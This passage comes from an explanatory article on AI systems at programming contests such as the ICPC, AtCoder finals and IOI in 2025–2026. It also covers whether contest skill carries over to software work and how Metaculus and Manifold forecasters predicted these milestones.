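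The ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them or check how much computing power it used. The result shows what Google's system could solve in five hours with far more computing power than a human team, whose members shared one computer.

### The contests of 2026

An agent from Sakana AI, a Japanese company, won a regular four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest against 804 people. The field was weaker than at the World Tour Finals, where 12 of the world's best contestants compete.

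At the 2026 finals, OpenAI's system won both divisions. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* set a single problem over two days and allowed any number of submissions, at least five minutes apart. The organizers had chosen a problem meant to favour people. Psyho told Understanding AI afterwards that people would probably have needed several extra days to match the system's score, but that this was difficult to estimate.

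The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems. OpenAI's system solved all of them and scored 8,300 points, while the best human scored 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). No human solved Problem C or E. The system had no internet access and was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small program around it to use more computing power. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the system could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

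Two of the five problems took the system hours: it solved Problem D after about three hours and several failed attempts, and Problem E later still. Psyho concluded that AI used to either find the answer quickly or get nowhere, but no longer does. This is a change from AlphaCode, whose later submissions were further guesses from the same pool.

The IOI followed in Tashkent in August. Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). During the contest, before the problems were public, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues ran an NVIDIA system on them, and it scored 535.4 (*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, 2026). The team kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access, but the IOI did not supervise the run or include it in the rankings.

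NVIDIA's system brought back much of AlphaCode's method. For each problem, it generated 200 programs and submitted ten that differed from one another. It then showed the model the subtask scores and some of the earlier programs, and asked for improved versions. After four rounds, it generated 1,000 more programs and used tests written by the model to choose the last ten submissions. In all, it generated about 1,800 programs per problem, compared with AlphaCode's million.

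Much of the system's success came from the judge's feedback. On the 2025 IOI problems, an earlier version averaged 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five, while a gold medal required 438.3. With one program per problem, it averaged only 304.

The 2026 victory was fairly narrow. After the contest, Ficek and colleagues repeated the test five times with their standard procedure, which generates fewer programs in the last round. Scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so the weakest run would have finished just behind Xu. The live run used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 chips, and the team describes the result as a comparison under equal time and submission limits, not equal resources.

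A single answer from a current model can be far weaker. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks, with one attempt each and medium reasoning effort. The model averaged 67.04 points out of 100 on one task, where the average contestant scored about 38, but it fell below the average contestant on the other two, scoring only 24.88 on Migrations. On *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark built from recent informatics olympiads, GPT-5 beat most contestants but not the top medallists. Anyone who uses a model without the setup of a contest entry should expect results closer to these.

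There is no ICPC result for 2026. ICPCNews had announced the World Finals in Dubai for 15 to 20 November, but ICPC now lists them for 4 to 9 April 2027.

Contest organizers have responded partly by separating people from machines. Codeforces restricted the use of AI tools, and the 2025 IOI and ICPC had separate tracks for AI systems. AtCoder instead staged its 2026 finals as exhibition matches between people and AI, with OpenAI as a sponsor, and offered an extra 600,000 yen to any human who won and beat the AI. Nobody earned the bonus, and the organizers gave OpenAI two "humanity surrenders" awards.

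### Did contest skill carry over to software work?

In 2022 Shore saw algorithms as a minor part of programming and working out what people want as its core. He accepted that AlphaCode's descendants might learn to do real programming work, but he suspected that somebody would still have to define the problem clearly. Programmers already write a precise specification, the source code, which a compiler turns into something a machine can run. On this view, a system like AlphaCode is a more powerful compiler, and using it well would still take specialized knowledge.

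He predicts that success at algorithm puzzles will be weak evidence of ability to do the rest of the job. He also predicts that people will still have to specify what they want, however good the tools become.

In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on two sets of software tasks as well as on contests. HackerRank Astra has 65 projects that require building features across several files with common web frameworks, and it has no public tests that a system could use to filter its solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs and requests from existing software projects, which a model must resolve by changing the code.

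The same models improved on Codeforces, Astra and SWE-bench Verified, but by different amounts. On Astra, o1 completed 63.92% of the tasks at the first attempt, about 3 points more than o1-preview and 13 more than GPT-4o. On SWE-bench Verified, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 8.1 points, o1 added 8.6, and o3 added another 22.8. Contest skill and software skill rose together, which counts against a strict separation between them. But the step from o1-preview to o1 raised the Codeforces rating by 415 points and the Astra score by only about 3, so a contest rating is a poor guide to how much a model has improved at building software.

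These results also don't show that practice at contests made the models better at software development. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 to reason about many kinds of problems, and that general training could have improved both their contest performance and their software development. NVIDIA's system was more clearly specialized for contests, and Ficek and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend beyond competitive programming.

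Lin and Cheng make a stronger claim for Gemini. They argue that the ICPC requires understanding a complex problem, planning a solution in several steps and carrying it out without mistakes, and that many scientific and engineering fields require the same skills. The planning and care probably do carry over. Understanding the problem is different in a contest, because the organizers have already specified completely what the program must do. The programs are also short. Psyho described the problems in AtCoder's algorithm finals as needing a lot of thought but relatively easy to implement. In a large software project, much of the difficulty comes from the existing code.

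SWE-bench Verified comes closer to that work, since the model has to change a program that other people wrote. But it can't test Shore's second prediction, because it excludes tasks with unclear descriptions. That is sensible for a benchmark, since it would be unfair to fail a model on a task that nobody has properly defined, but it removes the part of the job that Shore considered central. A fair test would give a system a vague request from a real customer, let it ask questions, and judge the software by whether the customer could use it and other people could later change it.

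## What did forecasters expect after AlphaCode, and were they right?

Forecasters correctly expected that no AI would beat the best human contestants in 2023 or 2024, but they mostly expected the big advances to come later than they did. In the clearest case, an AI system reached a gold-medal score at the IOI almost ten months before the date forecasters had settled on. Many of the forecasts came from a few dozen people or fewer, and some outcomes depended heavily on how the question was worded.

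### Solving 80% of problems at the first try

On 18 June 2021, more than seven months before DeepMind announced AlphaCode, Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, opened a question about when an AI will solve more than 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. For date questions, each user spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines these distributions into a community forecast. Half of the forecast's probability falls before the median date, and the middle half falls between the quartiles.

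In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), an essay about the language models of 2030, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt put AlphaCode level with the median Codeforces contestant. On APPS, a set of programming problems that Steinhardt considered harder, AlphaCode had scored 7.8% and a newer system, Parsel, 25.5%. Steinhardt cited the median Metaculus forecast, which was that a system would reach 80% on APPS in 2027. Steinhardt thought such a score would exceed all but the very best humans.

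The Metaculus median for the 2021 question hardly moved in later years. It was 27 April 2027 in October 2024, 5 April 2027 in July 2025 and 26 May 2027 in October 2025. Over that year, OpenAI presented o3, and another of its systems solved every problem at the ICPC World Finals. Much of this stability is probably due to forecasters not updating their predictions. The question had 139 forecasters in March 2025 and only 141 in October. By then the lower quartile, 27 September 2025, had passed, so about a quarter of the pooled probability was on dates that had gone by without the question resolving. These values are too late to show whether AlphaCode moved the forecast in 2022.

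The question was still open in October 2025, although OpenAI's system had solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems (92%) on its first submission. If the question depends on APPS, as Steinhardt's description suggests, only a reported APPS score can settle it, not a contest result. "First try" is also ambiguous. Willison quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the ICPC system selected which answers to submit, so its first submission may not have been the first program it wrote.

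The forecast date was more than two years too late by Steinhardt's standard of exceeding nearly all humans, since OpenAI's early o3 had reached the 99.8th percentile on Codeforces by the end of 2024. The forecast had not yet been resolved as a prediction of a benchmark score.

Metaculus users predicted the best score on the easiest APPS problems, called introductory, for each year from 2022 to 2025. Their median forecast was too high for one year (11.9%, when the best score was 7.08%) and too low for a later year (42.5%, when the best score was 54.5%). Both scores fell between the lower and upper quartiles of the forecasts, though the second was just a tenth of a percentage point below the upper quartile. Only six people forecast the first score and seven the second.

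One Manifold question, *When will a single model first achieve 10@k solve rate >= 90%*, used the same dataset and measure as AlphaCode. AlphaCode's best single model had solved 34.2% of the validation problems in that dataset, CodeContests. At one point, the question's nine traders thought 2025 was the most likely year, at 36%, and put 38% on 2026 to 2031. Reaching 90% may be harder than it sounds because DeepMind's judge seems to reject some correct programs.

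### A gold medal at the IOI

Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad in Informatics* (2022) opened on 13 September 2022, seven months after AlphaCode's announcement. The last median from its 42 forecasters was 28 November 2025, with quartiles of 1 March 2025 and 17 December 2026. Metaculus resolved the question to 3 February 2025, so the forecasters had put less than a quarter of their probability on that date or earlier.

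The Metaculus question required a system to earn the equivalent of a gold medal on the most recent IOI problems, under conditions close to the contestants'. The system had the usual time and 50 submissions per problem, with no internet access and no training on the problems. The question could resolve between contests, and in February 2025 the most recent IOI was the 2024 one. That month, OpenAI reported o3's gold-level score on the 2024 problems in a paper on reasoning models. A trader on Manifold credited that result when pointing out that the Metaculus question had resolved.

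Manifold is a prediction market, where users buy and sell shares in an outcome. Most of its markets use play money, which users can't cash out. Buying YES shares raises the price, which serves as an estimate of the outcome's probability. In a small market, one person can move the price a long way. After a jump in one IOI market, a trader explained that the "huge spike" happened because they had just discovered the market and had strong opinions.

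Manifold has versions of the market *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* with different deadlines. Each version's text includes AlphaCode's median-level result and the question of when an AI will perform as well as the top humans.

| Deadline | Price | Traders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 29% in September 2024, under 10% in November | 245 | NO |
| Before 2026 | 84% in January 2025, 87% in February | 27 | YES |
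| Before 2027 | 86% in April 2025 | 87 | Condition met in February 2025 |

The market for 2025 was at about 40% at some point after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and later at 12%. These prices show how opinion changed in the years after AlphaCode, but not how AlphaCode itself affected it.

### How the wording decided the result

All three markets depended on the Metaculus date, so 3 February 2025 resolved the first as NO and the second as YES. The date was about five weeks too late for the first. OpenAI had announced o3 before the end of 2024, and one trader on Manifold had bet that somebody would test it in time. Another user had explained that the date of the evaluation counted, so a model released in December and tested in January would be too late. The NO is therefore poor evidence that no AI could have achieved a gold-medal score in 2024. If OpenAI had run the test before the new year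 and published the result in February, a strict reading of the rule would have favoured YES.

The IOI's limit of 50 submissions per problem also mattered. OpenAI's o1-ioi fell far short of gold on the 2024 problems within that limit, and reached a gold-level score only when OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. When a trader asked whether a gold won by a method described on Twitter would count, another replied by citing the IOI's limit.

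The markets originally required the AI to be published before the contest. Their creator later replaced this rule with a ban on training data from the contest and offered to compensate anyone who had already traded. Under the old rule, o3 could not have qualified on the 2024 problems because it came out after that contest. The first gold would then have been OpenAI's score at the IOI in summer 2025, and the Metaculus median would have been about four months late instead of ten.

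None of these questions limited computing power beyond the contest's time limit, but Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* allowed an AI at most $80 of computing per Codeforces contest. Its author wanted to exclude "inefficient and massive computations" and named AlphaCode as an example. NVIDIA's run at the 2026 IOI used up to 760 chips, and $80 would be about ten cents per chip. A system that won gold under the other questions' rules could therefore be ineligible under Manifold's.

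Some traders also missed the result. The person who reported o3's gold on Manifold complained that apparently nobody there had noticed it, and the market for 2026 resolved only on 18 April. The market for 2027 was still at 86% that month, which reflects inattention more than doubt about AI, because o3 had already met its condition.

### Beating the best contestants

Forecasters gave AI almost no chance of winning a programming contest outright in 2023 or 2024. On Metaculus' *In 2023 will AI win a programming competition?*, 186 forecasters put the probability at 1%. RyanBeck (2024) asked a similar question about 2024, *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?*, and 489 forecasters put the probability at 0.8%. Both questions resolved to No.

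The 2024 version of Manifold's *Will AI outcompete best humans in competitive programming* links to DeepMind's announcement and was about whether DeepMind or anyone else would provide evidence that year of beating the best human competitors. In September 2024 it stood at 7%, with 28 traders. Another market, which accepted a win at any one of the IOI, the ICPC and Codeforces, stood at 14%. No AI met either market's condition. At the end of the year, the highest AI rating on Codeforces was about 2,700, compared with 3,985 for the highest-rated human.

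The two Metaculus forecasts had the most forecasters, and they were right. But we can't tell from two correct answers whether the chance was 1% or 10%. A low probability for one year also doesn't mean the event is far off. OpenAI's system outscored every team at the ICPC World Finals a little over eight months after 2024 ended.

Other traders expected too much. Manifold's *Will an AI model achieve superhuman ELO on Codeforces* required a laboratory to announce and verify a rating above 3985 by the end of 2025. In January 2025, traders gave this a 69% chance. o3's rating was about 1,050 points higher than o1's, and another gain of that size would still have fallen about 200 points short. Around March 2026, traders in another Manifold market gave a 72% chance that an AI would reach a superhuman rating by June 2027, so they evidently did not think one had already done so.

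That 69% came from only three traders, and they may have been more accurate about ability than about ratings. A laboratory can beat every human team at the ICPC without publishing a Codeforces rating, since the contest does not produce one.

### Why some people expected slower progress

In an online discussion in February 2022, one writer guessed that AlphaCode had made their expected date for human-level AI a few months to a year earlier. They would have been more worried if AlphaCode had gained more from extra samples. The writer modeled the percentage of problems solved as C × log₂(1 + k), where k is the number of samples and C measures how good the system is. AlphaCode solved about a third of the problems with 100,000 samples, which makes C about 2. Solving all of them would then take about 2^50 samples, or 10^15. With C at 10, about a thousand would be enough, and the writer admitted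 that it would be frightening if one or two innovations raised C to 10 or 20.

Google DeepMind later estimated that AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match AlphaCode's performance with a million. By this crude formula, C had roughly tripled in under two years. Reasoning models then raised the quality of each answer much further. The writer was right that more samples alone would not go far, but underestimated how quickly other researchers would improve the model.

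Traders on Manifold had a similar argument after GPT-4 came out. One took GPT-4's lack of improvement over GPT-3.5 on Codeforces as a definite reason to bet NO. Another replied that language models often improve abruptly at particular tasks, so the next large model might be very strong, especially with some fine-tuning. The second trader was closer to right, since OpenAI's o1 rated far above GPT-4o on Codeforces, though OpenAI attributes the gain to reinforcement learning rather than to a larger model.

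The same sceptical trader argued, more interestingly, that AI had become superhuman only in closed games, where a program can generate unlimited training data by playing against itself, and that programming did not really belong in that category. Programming in general may not, but contest problems come much closer than the trader allowed, because an automatic judge lets a model attempt a problem repeatedly and learn from the verdicts. Software work often has no such judge, so the failure of this argument is limited evidence about that work.

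### How these errors compare with other AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

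The forecast closest to AlphaCode's subject was about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest problems. Todd joined LEAP, a forecasting panel, in August 2025 and predicted a best score of 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average forecast from experts, superforecasters and the public. AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025, more than double Todd's forecast and a year before the deadline. This was a much larger error than the ten months on the IOI question.

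Todd gives two main reasons for such errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects a 10% score to rise by only two points will therefore guess far too low. This pattern can't continue up to 100%, but it explains how people who see a low score can misjudge how soon a high one will follow.

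Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports more accurate forecasts. In a survey about 2025, the median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine learning problems, was 1.1, and the result was 1.13. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs and requests, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. The best score was 55.0% when the survey began, so the forecasters were right to expect a large gain but somewhat overestimated it.

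The two assessments cover different people, periods and tests, so they don't contradict each other, but they are evidence against the idea that forecasters always expect too little. Nor do people always underestimate AI at contests and overestimate it at software, since forecasters have also underestimated it at software. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability. According to Todd, most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

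Earlier AI forecasts had a poor record. A review published by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, found that Metaculus had only narrowly beaten chance on AI questions. Most of those questions resolved before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and some were about topics with an unclear connection to AI progress, such as the world's fastest supercomputers. This record is a reason not to rely heavily on any single median forecast, whether it turned out early or late.

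Few of these questions deal with the step from contests to paid work. One exception is a Manifold market on whether "entry level" AI programmers would be in industrial use less than two years after a model became superhuman on a competitive programming benchmark. Traders put the chance at 68% in September 2024 and, according to Manifold, at 73% in January 2025. If the two years began with the ICPC result of September 2025, they end in September 2027.
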